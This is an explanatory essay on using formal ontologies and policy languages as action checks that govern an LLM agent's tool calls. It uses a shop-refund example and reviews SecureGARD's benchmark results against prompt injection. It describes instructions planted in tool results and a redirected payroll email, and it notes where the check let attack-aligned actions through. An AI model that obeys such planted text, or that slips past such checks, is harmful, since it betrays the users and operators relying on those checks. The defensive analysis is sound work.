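# Formal ontologies as specifications of what AI agents may do

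## What an ontology is and how it could limit an agent

In computer science, a formal ontology is a set of classes, relations and axioms, written in a logic, that describe a domain so that a program can draw conclusions about it. The word comes from the branch of philosophy that studies what exists. AI researchers adopted it in the 1980s, and Gruber (2009), in *Ontology (Definition)*, treats the modern ontology as something engineered to model knowledge about a domain. Biologists use ontologies to label what genes do, and hospitals use them to code diagnoses. In 2026 several groups proposed a newer use, in which an ontology helps determine which actions an AI agent may take and supplies the terms for recording what it did. Whether this can work depends partly on how the older and much larger ontologies fared, and partly on how much of the world an agent's rules have to describe.

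### A small ontology of refunds

An online shop makes a convenient domain. Its ontology could have the classes *payment*, *refund*, *order* and *manager*, and relations that link individual things to one another: a refund returns money on an order, a refund has an amount, a manager approves a refund. Then come the axioms, which are the statements the ontology takes as true:

- Every refund is a payment.
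- Nothing is both a payment and an order.
- A large refund is a refund of more than $200, and every refund of more than $200 is a large refund.

These general axioms make up the schema. Facts concern particular things, for example, that R17 is a refund, that its amount is $240, and that it returns money on order A1042. The literature often calls the schema the TBox and the facts the ABox, as Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) do in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*.

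A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from the schema and the facts, and reports contradictions. From the shop's ontology it derives that R17 is a payment, since R17 is a refund and every refund is a payment. It also derives that R17 is a large refund, since $240 is more than $200. Nobody typed in either statement. If a clerk later records R17 as an order, the reasoner reports a contradiction, because R17 is a payment and nothing can be both an order and a payment.

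"Follows" has an exact meaning here. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, define it through interpretations, which are possible ways for the world to be: a conclusion follows if it holds in every interpretation in which the axioms and facts all hold. In their example, Santiago is a city and every city is a place, so no interpretation can satisfy both statements and leave Santiago out of the places. For the shop, the same step in logical notation is

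$$\mathrm{Refund} \sqsubseteq \mathrm{Payment}, \quad \mathrm{Refund}(R17) \;\models\; \mathrm{Payment}(R17)$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "is a subclass of" and $\models$ means "entails".

A reasoner can't always draw every such conclusion. No algorithm can always halt with the right answer for ontologies that use the full range of features Hogan and colleagues list for OWL, the most widely used ontology language. A reasoner must therefore miss some conclusions, accept only ontologies in a restricted language, or run forever on some inputs. The restricted language seems the natural choice for a program that has to approve an action before it happens, because a reasoner that never halts leaves the customer waiting, and one that misses conclusions might fail to infer that R17 is a large refund.

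An ontology also fixes a convention. Hogan and colleagues compare two ontologies of events. One allows an event a single venue and a single starting time, and the other allows several of each, so the Olympics count as an event only under the second. Neither ontology is the correct one. The shop faces the same kind of choice over store credit, which some people would call a refund and others would not. Every rule about refunds then depends on that choice.

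### Taxonomies, database schemas, knowledge graphs and access lists

An ontology resembles several more familiar things, including a taxonomy, which is a hierarchy of classes. A taxonomy can record that every refund is a payment, but it cannot define a large refund by its amount or specify that no payment is an order.

A database schema is closer to an ontology, since it can enforce constraints on the data. Gruber distinguishes the two by their level of description. For example, a database identifies each customer by a key, which is a by-product of how the data is stored and corresponds to nothing in the shop itself. An ontology describes customers and refunds without committing to any form of storage.

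Databases and OWL ontologies also handle missing information differently. Suppose the shop adds the axiom that some manager approves every large refund. A database with a matching constraint rejects a large refund that lacks an approval. An OWL reasoner, given R17 and no approval, reports no error. OWL makes what Hogan and colleagues call the open world assumption, under which a statement that nobody has recorded may still be true, so the reasoner infers that some manager approved R17 and that the record does not yet name this manager. This inference is valid, but it does not prevent an unapproved refund. A program that controls refunds has to check the record for an approval and refuse the refund if it finds none.

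A knowledge graph represents data as a graph, with things as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that definitions vary. Under their inclusive definition, a single edge can express a simple statement such as "R17 returns money on A1042", but a general statement such as "every refund is a payment" requires an ontology or a set of rules. An ontology can thus be part of a knowledge graph, where it lets a program infer statements that people didn't enter.

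An access-control list is the least like an ontology and the closest to the job of limiting an agent. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *access control list* as a list of entities, with their access rights, that are authorized to use a resource. Such a list could let the agent's account use the refund tool, but it cannot specify the amount of a refund.

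Policy languages fall in between. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets an administrator write conditions on who makes a request and what the request contains. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which one user, John, may process refunds of "$500 or less". The rule written for this requirement permits only amounts below $500, so on its own it would stop John from processing a refund of exactly $500. A search for contradictions cannot catch a small error like this, because the rule is consistent.

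### Agents, tool calls and the action check

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task over many steps and can use outside functions, called tools. The programmer Willison (2025) collected rival definitions for years before settling on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*.

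The agent in the running example works in customer service for the online shop. It has three tools, for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending email. Its one special rule is that refunds above $200 need a manager's approval.

A tool call is a request by the agent to run one of these functions with specific arguments, such as `issue_refund(order="A1042", amount=240)`. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the shop's software usually sends the model the customer's message and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The software, not the model, runs the function and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

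This arrangement leaves room for an action check, a program outside the model that allows, blocks or holds a tool call before it runs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that security engineers should treat the model as an untrusted party and put the rules where it cannot bypass them, because nobody can predict its output with certainty and an attacker can plant instructions in the text it reads. AWS's check sits at a gateway between agents and tools and became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It uses Cedar policies and does not need an ontology, but an ontology-based check would sit in the same place.

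In the shop, a customer might write that a $240 coat arrived torn. The agent looks up the order and requests a refund of $240. The check assigns this call to the class *refund*, a step known as grounding, and the reasoner derives that it is a large refund. The check searches the record for a manager's approval, finds none and holds the call. A manager looks at photographs of the coat and approves the refund. Once the approval is added to the facts, the check allows the same call.

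The check's reliability depends heavily on where it gets its facts. AWS illustrates this with a bulk-discount example, in which the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the quantity and product types come from the model's own call. In the refund case, the amount can safely come from the call because the tool pays out exactly the amount the check read. An argument such as `manager_approved=true` would be worthless because the agent could set it itself, so the approval has to come from a source that the agent cannot write to. A check at a gateway also governs only the calls that pass through the gateway.

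An ontology would relate the values a tool accepts to other things, and it would let one rule cover many tools. Ordinary tool-calling software already enforces what *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) calls syntactic constraints, for instance that an argument is a number or comes from a fixed list. The paper proposes semantic constraints for industrial systems, which draw the permitted values from an ontology that also links each value to things such as failure codes and regulatory standards. To see how one rule can cover many tools, suppose the shop adds a tool that issues store credit. A rule about the class *refund* will cover the new tool once somebody decides that store credit belongs to that class, whereas a rule that names the old refund tool will not. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds its action check on this kind of transfer. However, somebody now has to classify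 every tool correctly.

### The argument from the older ontologies

People have tried before to write down large parts of the world as axioms, and the results give grounds for doubt about using the method on agents. The argument runs as follows:

1. Large hand-built ontologies ran into gaps, contradictions, disputed cases and high upkeep.
2. These limits come from formalising an open-ended domain by hand.
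3. The actions of a general agent form such a domain.
4. So ontologies of permissible action will meet the same limits.

Premise 1 is based on the record of four projects. Cyc, begun in 1984, is an attempt to write out common-sense knowledge by hand as logical axioms. SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, is a free public ontology. With its extensions for subjects from finance to weather, it has about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms. SNOMED CT is a terminology for health records with more than 360,000 concepts, used in more than eighty countries according to SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?*. The Gene Ontology describes the functions of genes. It has 38,263 terms, with 14.7 million annotations that apply them to particular gene products, according to its release notice *Important* (2026).

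All four mainly describe how things are. For example, SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Introduction* says that the definitions in SNOMED CT express "what is always true about the meaning of concepts". The shop's rule about managers is different because an agent can break it without making it false, and a logic needs extra features to express that. The comparison between old and new ontologies is therefore imperfect, but it is still useful because a rule about large refunds can't apply to anything without a description of what a refund is.

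Premise 2 is a causal claim and probably the hardest of the three to test, because the older projects were very large as well as open-ended, and the sciences they described kept changing. If size alone caused the trouble, a shop with thirty axioms avoids it. But if the cause was that people mean different things by the same word, the shop can have the same trouble, as the question of store credit shows.

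The main reply, which concerns premise 3, is that an agent's tools and duties may form a much smaller domain than common sense. The shop's agent has three tools, and its ontology never needs to include the fact that water is wet. Strictly, the argument does not establish its conclusion for this agent, because the conclusion covers every ontology of permissible action but premise 3 covers only general agents.

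Some evidence supports the reply. AWS generates the vocabulary for its policies automatically from the tools' descriptions, so the list of things an agent can request through the gateway is complete from the start, unlike any list of diseases. Zhou and colleagues instead generate the tools from the ontology, in a system that extracts data from chemistry papers, and the agent can create or change a record only through those tools. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, uses ontologies written by a human expert for healthcare billing compliance and the disclosure of security vulnerabilities. The disclosure ontology has just twelve processes. These systems show that such an ontology can start small, but they are too new to show much about how it holds up over time.

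A professional domain can also grow. Clinical medicine is far narrower than common sense, but the US National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT International Edition* lists a new international release of SNOMED CT for every month of 2026 up to November.

A gap also does less damage if the action check refuses whatever no rule permits, as the AWS gateway does by default. A missing rule then leads to a delay or a wrong refusal for the customer, but the shop pays nothing out. This protection fails if the call fits a permitted class and the harm lies in something the ontology has no term for. For example, two refunds of $120 on the same coat would each pass the shop's rule. If someone anticipates this problem, the shop can add a rule about running totals, which AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists among the conditions its policies can express.

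The number of tools is a poor measure of the size of the domain. Anthropic publishes ready-made tool definitions for running shell commands and for controlling a desktop or a browser, and an agent with only the shell tool can do nearly anything a computer can do. Even the shop's agent has an open-ended tool, email. An order lookup takes an order number, and a refund takes an order number and an amount, but an email can contain any sentence. If the agent emails a customer that $500 is on its way, the rules for email allow it. The ontology has no class for a promise, so the rule about managers is never applied.

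## How a logic can express permission

The shop's rule about managers concerns what the agent may do, but OWL has no built-in notion of "may". Anyone who wants a reasoner to help decide whether a refund can go ahead has to build that notion from other parts. Researchers have tried several approaches since the 1990s. The approaches mostly agree on simple requests but give different answers when the record is incomplete, when two rules conflict, or when somebody has already broken a rule.

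### Possible, authorised and right

The refund tool pays whatever amount it receives, so a $5,000 refund is possible even if nobody has authorised it. The shop's rule depends only on the amount, so a $150 refund to a customer who tore the coat himself is authorised, but it is probably not right. It may be right to refund $240 at once to a customer stranded without money, even if the only manager is asleep and the rule forbids it.

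*Heterogeneous Active Agents* (Eiter, Subrahmanian and Pick, 1998) describes IMPACT, an agent platform that treats possibility and authorisation separately. An IMPACT specification lists the actions an agent can take in principle, with each action's preconditions and effects. A separate set of rules then gives actions a status such as permitted or forbidden. An action that cannot run in the current state is never permitted, but many actions that can run are not permitted either. The formalism provides no way to judge whether the rules are good, so that is left to the people who write them.

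OWL has no built-in statuses such as "permitted" or "obligatory". Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, defines them by treating some possible worlds as acceptable. An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, and permitted if it happens in at least one. OWL doesn't mark interpretations as acceptable or unacceptable, only as satisfying the axioms or not. The shop can name a class *PermittedRefund*, but the reasoner would draw the same conclusions if the name were *BlueRefund*. The permission comes from the action check, which allows the call based on the class.

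### Three ways to write the refund rule

The most direct method is to define a class of permitted actions. If a small refund is one of $200 or less, the shop's rule becomes

$$\mathrm{PermittedRefund} \equiv \mathrm{SmallRefund} \sqcup (\mathrm{LargeRefund} \sqcap \exists\,\mathrm{approvedBy}.\mathrm{Manager})$$

In words, a refund is permitted exactly when it is small, or when it is large and some manager approved it. KAoS, a policy system that Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues developed in Florida in the early 2000s, builds on this idea by having each policy attach an authorisation or an obligation to a class of actions in an ontology. A reasoner can then detect a possible conflict by testing whether a permitted class and a forbidden class could share a member.

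Another method leaves the ontology purely descriptive and puts a policy layer on top of it. Rei, a policy language for networks of phones, printers and other devices, works this way. Kagal, Finin and Joshi, in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, give it four kinds of policy: rights, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations, which waive an obligation. In Rei's style, the refund rule takes two lines:

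```
has(shopAgent, right(issueRefund(R), (smallRefund(R))))
has(shopAgent, right(issueRefund(R), (largeRefund(R), approvedBy(R,M), manager(M))))
```

The ontology supplies the terms *small refund* and *manager*, and the policy grants the right. Kagal and her co-authors wrote the conditions in the programming language Prolog because the web ontology languages they examined did not support variables such as R and M the way they needed. Kagal's *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0* describes a later version that expresses the policies in a small dialect of OWL. According to UMBC ebiquity's *Rei*, however, the engine that answers questions about permissions runs in XSB, a logic-programming system.

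IMPACT's rules also form a policy layer, with five statuses: permitted, forbidden, obligatory, waived and done. In an example from tax collection, the agent compares the income a person declares with the income their employers report. It must audit anyone who declares less than 70% of the reported figure, may audit anyone who declares less than 80%, and must not audit anyone who declares more than 80%. Jane Shady declares 78,000, while her employers report 100,000. The agent may therefore audit her or leave her alone, and both outcomes are valid under the basic semantics.

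The best-known policy layer is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a web standard for stating what people may do with digital content. In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a permission can include a duty that somebody has to fulfil first, such as paying €5 before playing a song. For the shop, the permission would cover large refunds and the duty would be to obtain approval. One of ODRL's gaps is that it has no compound actions. *Towards ODRL 3.0* (Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule meant to stop artists from both remixing and covering the same recording, which splits into a ban on remixes and a ban on covers. Similarly, a shop that wanted to stop the agent from giving both a refund and store credit on the same order would end up banning refunds and banning store credit.

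*ARGOS* (Pathirage, Seneviratne and McGuinness, 2025) applies a policy layer to LLM agents to control the database queries they write. Nobody can list these queries in advance, so the policies refer to what each part of a query does with a table or column. For example, an agent might be allowed to filter employees by department but not to display the department. The ontology could answer all 25 questions that its designers set for it, which is evidence that the vocabulary is rich enough, but they did not test it on queries from a working agent. The rule for tables that are off limits for processing may also need checking. As printed, it lacks a condition that the matching rule for columns has, so a policy that only forbids displaying a table would also forbid filtering with it.

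Finally, the shop can attach preconditions to the action itself. Rei describes an action by its name, its targets, its preconditions and its effects. Printing a page, for example, requires a cartridge and paper, and leaves one sheet fewer. The refund becomes

```
action(issueRefund, [Order],
       (amount(Order,A), (A =< 200 ; managerApproved(Order,A))),
       refunded(Order,A))
```

where the semicolon means "or". This has a practical advantage, because a check can report exactly which condition is missing and a planning program can go and get the approval. But it puts the approval on a par with paper in a printer. A printer without paper can't print, whereas the refund tool pays perfectly well without a manager. If a refund slips through unapproved, the description implies that it never happened. A policy layer seems the better choice for an agent, since it leaves the description true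 and can still mark the refund as unauthorised.

### Strong and weak permission

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of "permitted". An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if an authority has also considered the act and decided to allow it. If somebody connects a tool for changing delivery addresses to the shop's agent and nobody writes a rule about it, changing an address is weakly but not strongly permitted.

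Default deny is the policy of refusing whatever nobody has shown to be permitted, so it requires strong permission. Default allow accepts weak permission. In IMPACT, a programmer can choose default deny with a single rule for each action $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{F}\alpha \leftarrow \neg\mathbf{P}\alpha$$

This makes $\alpha$ forbidden unless it is permitted. Without the rule, an action can have neither status.

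ODRL's designers were slow to settle whether a policy allows actions it does not mention. A correspondent pointed out that lawyers would ask about this. Iannella, an editor of the standard, replied that the general idea was to allow only what a policy explicitly stated, but that he could find no such statement in the current model. Version 1.1 had contained one. W3C's *Formal semantics*, a draft that describes how software should evaluate ODRL policies, now treats the default as an optional setting with three possible values. One company's system could therefore allow a call that another's would block under the same policy.

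*Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) uses default deny. To get default allow instead, a policy writer can add a permission that matches every event. Prohibitions then make exceptions to that permission, but there is no way to permit an exception to a prohibition. ARGOS instead converts every permission into prohibitions, because its reasoner works only with prohibitions. This is safe only as long as the conversion covers everything. A column added to the database later would have no prohibition until the conversion runs again.

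Default deny is the obvious choice for an agent that handles money, but it is weaker than von Wright's definition suggests, because a program can't determine which cases the authority had in mind. When the shop permitted the agent to send email, a manager presumably thought about order updates and not about emails promising $500, but the check treats both as expressly granted.

### A $250 refund with no recorded approval

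Suppose the agent requests refund R18 for $250. The record contains the amount and the order but no approval. The reasoning from the class definition above goes as follows.

1. $250 is more than $200, so R18 is a large refund. It is permitted only if some manager approved it.
2. Under the open-world assumption, the missing record leaves both possibilities open. In one interpretation a manager called Maria approved R18, and in another nobody did. Both fit the axioms and the facts.
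3. "R18 is permitted" therefore does not follow, and neither does "R18 is not permitted".
4. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that the program cannot derive counts as false. No approval is derivable, so nobody approved R18, and it is not permitted.

An open-world reasoner is correct to leave R18 undecided, but the check must still allow or refuse the refund. A check that allows only refunds that are provably permitted will refuse R18, while one that blocks only refunds that are provably not permitted will allow the $250 payment.

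Adding the earlier axiom that some manager approves each large refund, which looks the most like the shop's rule, would make things worse because the reasoner would conclude that every large refund is permitted. For R18, it would infer an unnamed approver, as it did for R17, and then conclude from the class definition that R18 is permitted.

Closed-world reasoning avoids this as long as the program searches the record for an approval. Rei's "not" works this way, so a negated condition holds when Rei cannot prove the condition. The conclusion is provisional, so if a manager approves R18 an hour later, the program replaces "not permitted" with "permitted". OWL never withdraws a conclusion when someone adds facts, so it cannot express the default on its own.

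Missing values still need care, because in the semantics of Salas and colleagues any simple condition on a missing value is false. A permission for large refunds whose approver has the role of manager works as intended, because R18 has no approver and so the permission does not apply. The shop might instead write a prohibition on large refunds whose approver has a role *other than* manager. That condition is also false for R18, so the prohibition does not apply, and the refund would go through under default allow.

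The closed-world answer can also be wrong. If Maria approved R18 by telephone and nobody has entered the approval yet, the check wrongly concludes that nobody approved R18 and refuses the refund. A third verdict of "unknown" handles this better, and SecureGARD, the action check mentioned earlier, has three verdicts. The shop could use an open-world reasoner to test whether the refund is provably permitted and whether it is provably not permitted, and hold the call if neither can be proved. For this to work, the shop has to leave out the misleading axiom and let managers record refusals as well as approvals.

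| What the record contains | Open-world reasoner | Closed-world program | Check with three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager's approval | Permitted | Permitted | Allow |
| A statement that no manager approves | Not permitted | Not permitted | Block |
| Nothing about approval | Neither follows | Not permitted | Hold and ask a manager |

### When two rules conflict

Suppose the shop has one rule that the agent may refund any order under $200 and another that it may not refund gift cards. A $50 gift card falls under both. In IMPACT, a program that unconditionally permits and forbids the same executable action has no acceptable set of actions, so the agent does nothing, even on matters unrelated to gift cards. An OWL ontology also fails if the conflict amounts to a logical contradiction, because every statement then follows from it.

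The simplest remedy is to let prohibitions override permissions, a rule usually called deny overrides. Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses at its gateway, follows this rule. The rule always gives an answer, and a cautious one, but it means that a separate permission can't create an exception to a prohibition. If the shop wants to refund gift cards within an hour of purchase, it has to rewrite the prohibition to exclude those refunds.

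Specific-over-general handles exceptions more naturally. Gift cards bought within the last hour are a subclass of gift cards, so the rule about them takes precedence. An ontology is useful because a reasoner can work out which class contains which. But suppose another rule allows refunds on anything a gold member buys. Gift cards and gold members' purchases overlap, and neither class contains the other, so specificity doesn't determine what happens when a gold member returns a gift card. The shop still needs a fallback, probably deny overrides.

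ODRL lets whoever writes a policy choose how to resolve conflicts between permissions and prohibitions. The conflict setting can let permissions override prohibitions, let prohibitions override permissions, or void the whole policy, which is the default. In a W3C example, one policy permits using a document and another prohibits printing it, which is a kind of use. Both policies let permissions override prohibitions, so printing is allowed. It would be forbidden if the more specific rule took precedence.

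Rei lets an administrator set priorities between named rules or whole policies, so that a school's policy can override a department's, for example. The administrator can also choose whether rights or prohibitions take precedence for certain actions or agents. Kagal and colleagues argue that their engine therefore always either allows or denies a request, and never does both. However, a badly chosen priority will still produce the wrong decision.

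### Rules for after a rule is broken

Some rules apply only when someone has broken another rule. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty rules. The shop might have these three:

- The agent must not pay a large refund without approval.
- If it does not pay one, it must not send managers an incident report.
- If it does pay one, it must send an incident report.

Suppose a fault in the gateway lets the agent pay $300 without approval. The sensible conclusion is that it should now send a report, but this is hard to derive in standard deontic logic without contradiction, as Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with an example of the same form. In the usual formalisation, the first two rules entail that the agent ought not to send a report, because in every acceptable world it made no unapproved payment and has nothing to report. The third rule and the payment entail that it ought to send one, and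 standard deontic logic does not allow both.

IMPACT has a different difficulty. In its strict semantics, an agent does everything it is obliged to do and only what it is permitted to do, so a rule that begins "if the agent is taking a forbidden action" can never apply. The shop can avoid this by requiring a report whenever the record shows a payment without an approval. Eiter and colleagues also define a weaker semantics for cases where an agent cannot meet all its obligations. If an agent must serve two requests but can serve only one, the strict semantics has no solution, while the weaker one lets the agent serve either.

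ODRL has explicit constructions for these cases. In one of W3C's examples, an organisation must not index a dataset, and must anonymise the data if it does. In another, a person who fails to delete a document must pay €10 to charity and still delete the document. The ODRL Information Model notes that this can be impossible if the original duty had a deadline, and recommends some way of relaxing the deadline. The shop would have the same problem, because nobody can approve a refund in advance once the agent has paid it. A report is a better remedy than a late approval. ODRL also resets a prohibition to "not infringed" once the remedy is complete, so a shop that wants to count its unapproved refunds has to keep a separate record of them.

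### Expressive power and computing cost

A richer language can express more rules, but a reasoner may take far longer to draw conclusions from them. The table gives the standard worst-case results for deciding whether a statement follows from the rules. OWL 2 EL and OWL 2 DL are restricted versions of OWL, and first-order logic is the general logic of "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not".

| Language | Worst case | Effect on the refund rule |
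|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 EL | Polynomial time | Has no way to write "more than $200" |
| OWL 2 DL | Decidable, but complete for nondeterministic double-exponential time | Can compare an amount with a fixed $200 |
| First-order logic | Undecidable | Can state the whole rule and compare any two amounts |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the ontology's size. Double-exponential growth is on the order of $2^{2^n}$, which is impractical for large ontologies that reach it, although thirty axioms about refunds are unlikely to cause trouble. For first-order logic, a program can eventually confirm every statement that follows from the axioms, but it may run forever on one that does not. An action check could set a time limit and refuse the call when it expires. This is safe under default deny, but it would refuse some calls that a faster program would have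 allowed.

OWL 2 EL can still express most of the rule. It has no "or", but the shop can write one axiom that permits small refunds and another that permits large refunds with a manager's approval. Another program then has to compare the amount with $200 and label the refund as large or small. Accepting this limitation makes sense if the ontology has hundreds of thousands of classes, but it is hardly necessary for the shop.

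ARGOS adds rules written in SWRL to an OWL 2 DL ontology. The full combination is undecidable, so reasoners commonly apply such rules only to things named in the record. This helps with permissions, because a rule that requires a named manager would not match the unnamed manager the reasoner inferred for R18.

Closed-world reasoning can also take less computation. Salas and colleagues translate a basic ODRL policy into a first-order query that an ordinary database can answer from a finite list of events. First-order logic is undecidable when a program has to consider every possible world, but here the program checks only the one in the record. Checking a set of actions is harder. Eiter and colleagues proved that deciding whether the actions can run in some order is NP-complete, even when they only add and delete rows in a database. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial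 time.

Rules about time are the hardest to express in OWL. Standard OWL 2 can compare a date or an amount with a fixed value, but it cannot compare two recorded values. It therefore cannot require that an approval's timestamp be earlier than the payment's, or that a refund be no larger than the amount the manager approved. It also lacks the temporal logic operators "until" and "eventually", so it cannot express "an approval stays valid until a manager revokes it" or "every refund is eventually followed by a receipt". Nor can it add up amounts, so it cannot limit the total refunded on an order within 24 hours.

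IMPACT can express a limit on totals in some cases. An example in the University of Maryland's *Agent action constraints* prevents two orders from running at the same time if their combined cost exceeds the available budget. With a limit of $200, the same kind of constraint would stop two simultaneous $120 refunds on the same coat. If the second refund comes a day later, the agent's database has to keep a running total to stop it. An OWL-based check can work the same way if another program adds up the refunds and records $240 as a fact about the order. The reasoner then only has to compare that figure with $200.

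## Checking an agent's actions against an ontology

An action check must determine which class a tool call belongs to, what that class requires, and whether the record meets those requirements. SecureGARD, which Xiong and colleagues published in November 2026, uses an ontology to do this. Their tests give a first idea of how much the ontology contributes.

### From tool call to verdict

When the model proposes a call, SecureGARD first grounds it by assigning it to an action class and recording the action's effects, the role of each argument, and the context, including where each argument came from. Every later step depends on getting the class right, but Xiong and colleagues report no error rate for grounding.

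The schema links action classes to states, which are conditions such as "a manager has approved this refund". It does so through four relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| requires | The state must hold before the action | A large refund requires a manager's approval |
| establishes | The action makes the state true | A refund establishes that the shop has refunded the order |
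| invalidates | The action makes the state false or unusable | A refund uses up the approval |
| observes | The action's result can show whether the state holds | A search of the approvals log can show that a manager approved |

SecureGARD then compares the action's requirements with the facts it has verified during the current task:

$$M_t = \mathrm{Req}_{\mathcal{T}}(x_t) \setminus \mathrm{State}(\mathcal{A}_t)$$

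Here $x_t$ is the grounded action at step $t$, $\mathcal{T}$ is the schema, $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the set of verified facts, and $M_t$ is the set of requirements still missing. For example, R18 is the $250 refund with no recorded approval. If it requires an existing order and a manager's approval, and the facts include only the order, then $M_t$ contains the approval.

The verdict follows from $M_t$ and from what Xiong and colleagues call the execution boundary, a set of limits based on the user's request, the tools' capabilities and the sources of the arguments:

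- **Forbidden:** the action violates the boundary.
- **Waiting:** the action is within the boundary, but $M_t$ is not empty.
- **Ready:** the action is within the boundary and $M_t$ is empty.

The subtraction is a closed-world step, but it would only delay R18. SecureGARD records the missing requirement and lets the model propose a step that might meet it, such as searching the approvals log. The search has to pass the same check, and so does the refund when the model tries again.

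Once an action succeeds, the system updates its facts:

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = (\mathcal{A}_t \setminus \mathrm{Inv}_{\mathcal{T}}(x_t)) \cup \mathrm{Est}_{\mathcal{T}}(x_t) \cup \mathrm{Obs}_{\mathcal{T}}(x_t, o_t)$$

It removes the states that the action invalidates, then adds the states that the action establishes and those that the tool's result $o_t$ confirms. For example, after the shop pays R18, it removes the approval from the facts, so a second large refund would need a new approval. Neither the model's own statements nor free text in a tool's result can add a fact.

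Xiong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send the file payroll.pdf to Dora. An email that the agent reads contains someone else's address and a claim that it is already verified. If the model proposes sending the file there, the call has to wait, because the schema requires a verified recipient and the email's claim cannot establish one. The schema also lists a contact lookup as an action that can observe the missing state. The lookup passes the check and returns Dora's real address, which conflicts with the one in the call, so SecureGARD then forbids the call.

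The ontology requires a verified recipient and specifies how to verify one, but the address comes from the contact list. If Dora's entry were wrong, the check would approve the wrong address.

Not every system of this kind makes an action wait for missing facts. In *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes actions in simulated factories, a survival game and household tasks, and a program checks them against conditions that the system learned from past records. A violated condition blocks an action, but a missing reading alone does not. In the survival game, 70 of the model's 245 initial proposals broke a condition that the system had learned correctly, and the check redirected all 70. A rival system that kept its rules in plain language carried out 20 commands that broke the same conditions. Allowing actions despite missing readings makes sense in a game, where a failed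 attempt uses up a turn. In the shop, it would let R18 through because nothing in the record contradicts an approval.

### Results on three benchmarks

Xiong and colleagues tested SecureGARD on AgentDojo, ASB and AgentDyn, which give an agent ordinary tasks and plant instructions in its tools' results. The tests measure how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often the attack achieves its goal. AgentDyn is the hardest of the three for a defence. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote its 60 tasks, which take 7.1 steps on average. Each one requires the agent to change its plan as it learns more and to follow some helpful instructions from third parties.

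The table shows the percentages for an undefended agent, followed by those for the same agent with SecureGARD.

| Model | Benchmark | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 67.4 → 58.8 | 37.3 → 61.6 | 27.3 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ASB | 51.7 → 34.8 | 37.7 → 32.5 | 49.1 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn | 46.7 → 20.0 | 35.7 → 22.5 | 50.0 → 0 |
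| Qwen3.8-Flash | AgentDojo | 87.3 → 61.4 | 69.9 → 69.8 | 2.8 → 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | ASB | 23.7 → 35.3 | 14.8 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | AgentDyn | 73.3 → 26.7 | 69.6 → 21.2 | 2.2 → 0 |

No attack succeeded in any of the six settings, nor when the designers ran AgentDojo with four different random seeds (1,908 attacked runs in total) or tried five different models. The AgentDojo results may be somewhat too favorable, however. The designers set aside half of the tasks for testing, yet they report results on 97 tasks, the number Li and colleagues give for the whole benchmark. They had therefore probably used some of those tasks to develop the ontology. ASB and AgentDyn do not have this problem, because the designers froze the ontology before running them.

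In most settings, the defence greatly reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. With Qwen3.8-Flash on AgentDyn, the undefended agent completed 44 of the 60 tasks when nobody attacked it, and the defended agent completed 16. Only 2.2% of the attacks on the undefended agent succeeded, or about 12 of the 560 test cases. The shop would probably not give up most of an agent's useful work to prevent so few attacks, unless each one was very expensive. The defence looks much more worthwhile with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, where it cut the attack success rate from 27.3% to zero and the agent completed far more tasks under attack than it did without the defence.

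But GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, was already old when the paper appeared. The much newer Qwen3.8-Flash resisted most of the planted instructions without help, so the results for GPT-4o-mini probably overstate how much a current agent would gain. This affects how to judge the ontology's contribution, because the designers used only GPT-4o-mini for their detailed analyses.

### How much of the protection came from the ontology

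SecureGARD also contains a defence that does not depend on judging actions. Before the model reads a tool's result, the system processes it and may alter parts of it, leaving the unaffected fields intact. To see where attacks failed, Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacked AgentDojo runs:

| Event | Runs |
|---|---|
| The input processing altered at least one tool result | 421 |
| The model proposed an action in line with the attack | 38 |
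| The check rejected or deferred such an action | 13 |
| The agent carried out such an action | 26 |
| The attack achieved its goal | 0 |

The rows overlap because a run can contain several proposals. At the undefended success rate of 27.3%, about 130 attacks would have succeeded in 477 runs. But the model proposed an action in line with the attack in only 38 of them, so most of the attacks that would have worked seem to have failed before the check had anything to stop. The most likely reason is the input processing.

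The check also let an attack-aligned action through in about two-thirds of those 38 runs. None of these actions completed the attacker's objective, so the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks. Someone who runs a real agent might still care about a harmful step, even if the attack fails.

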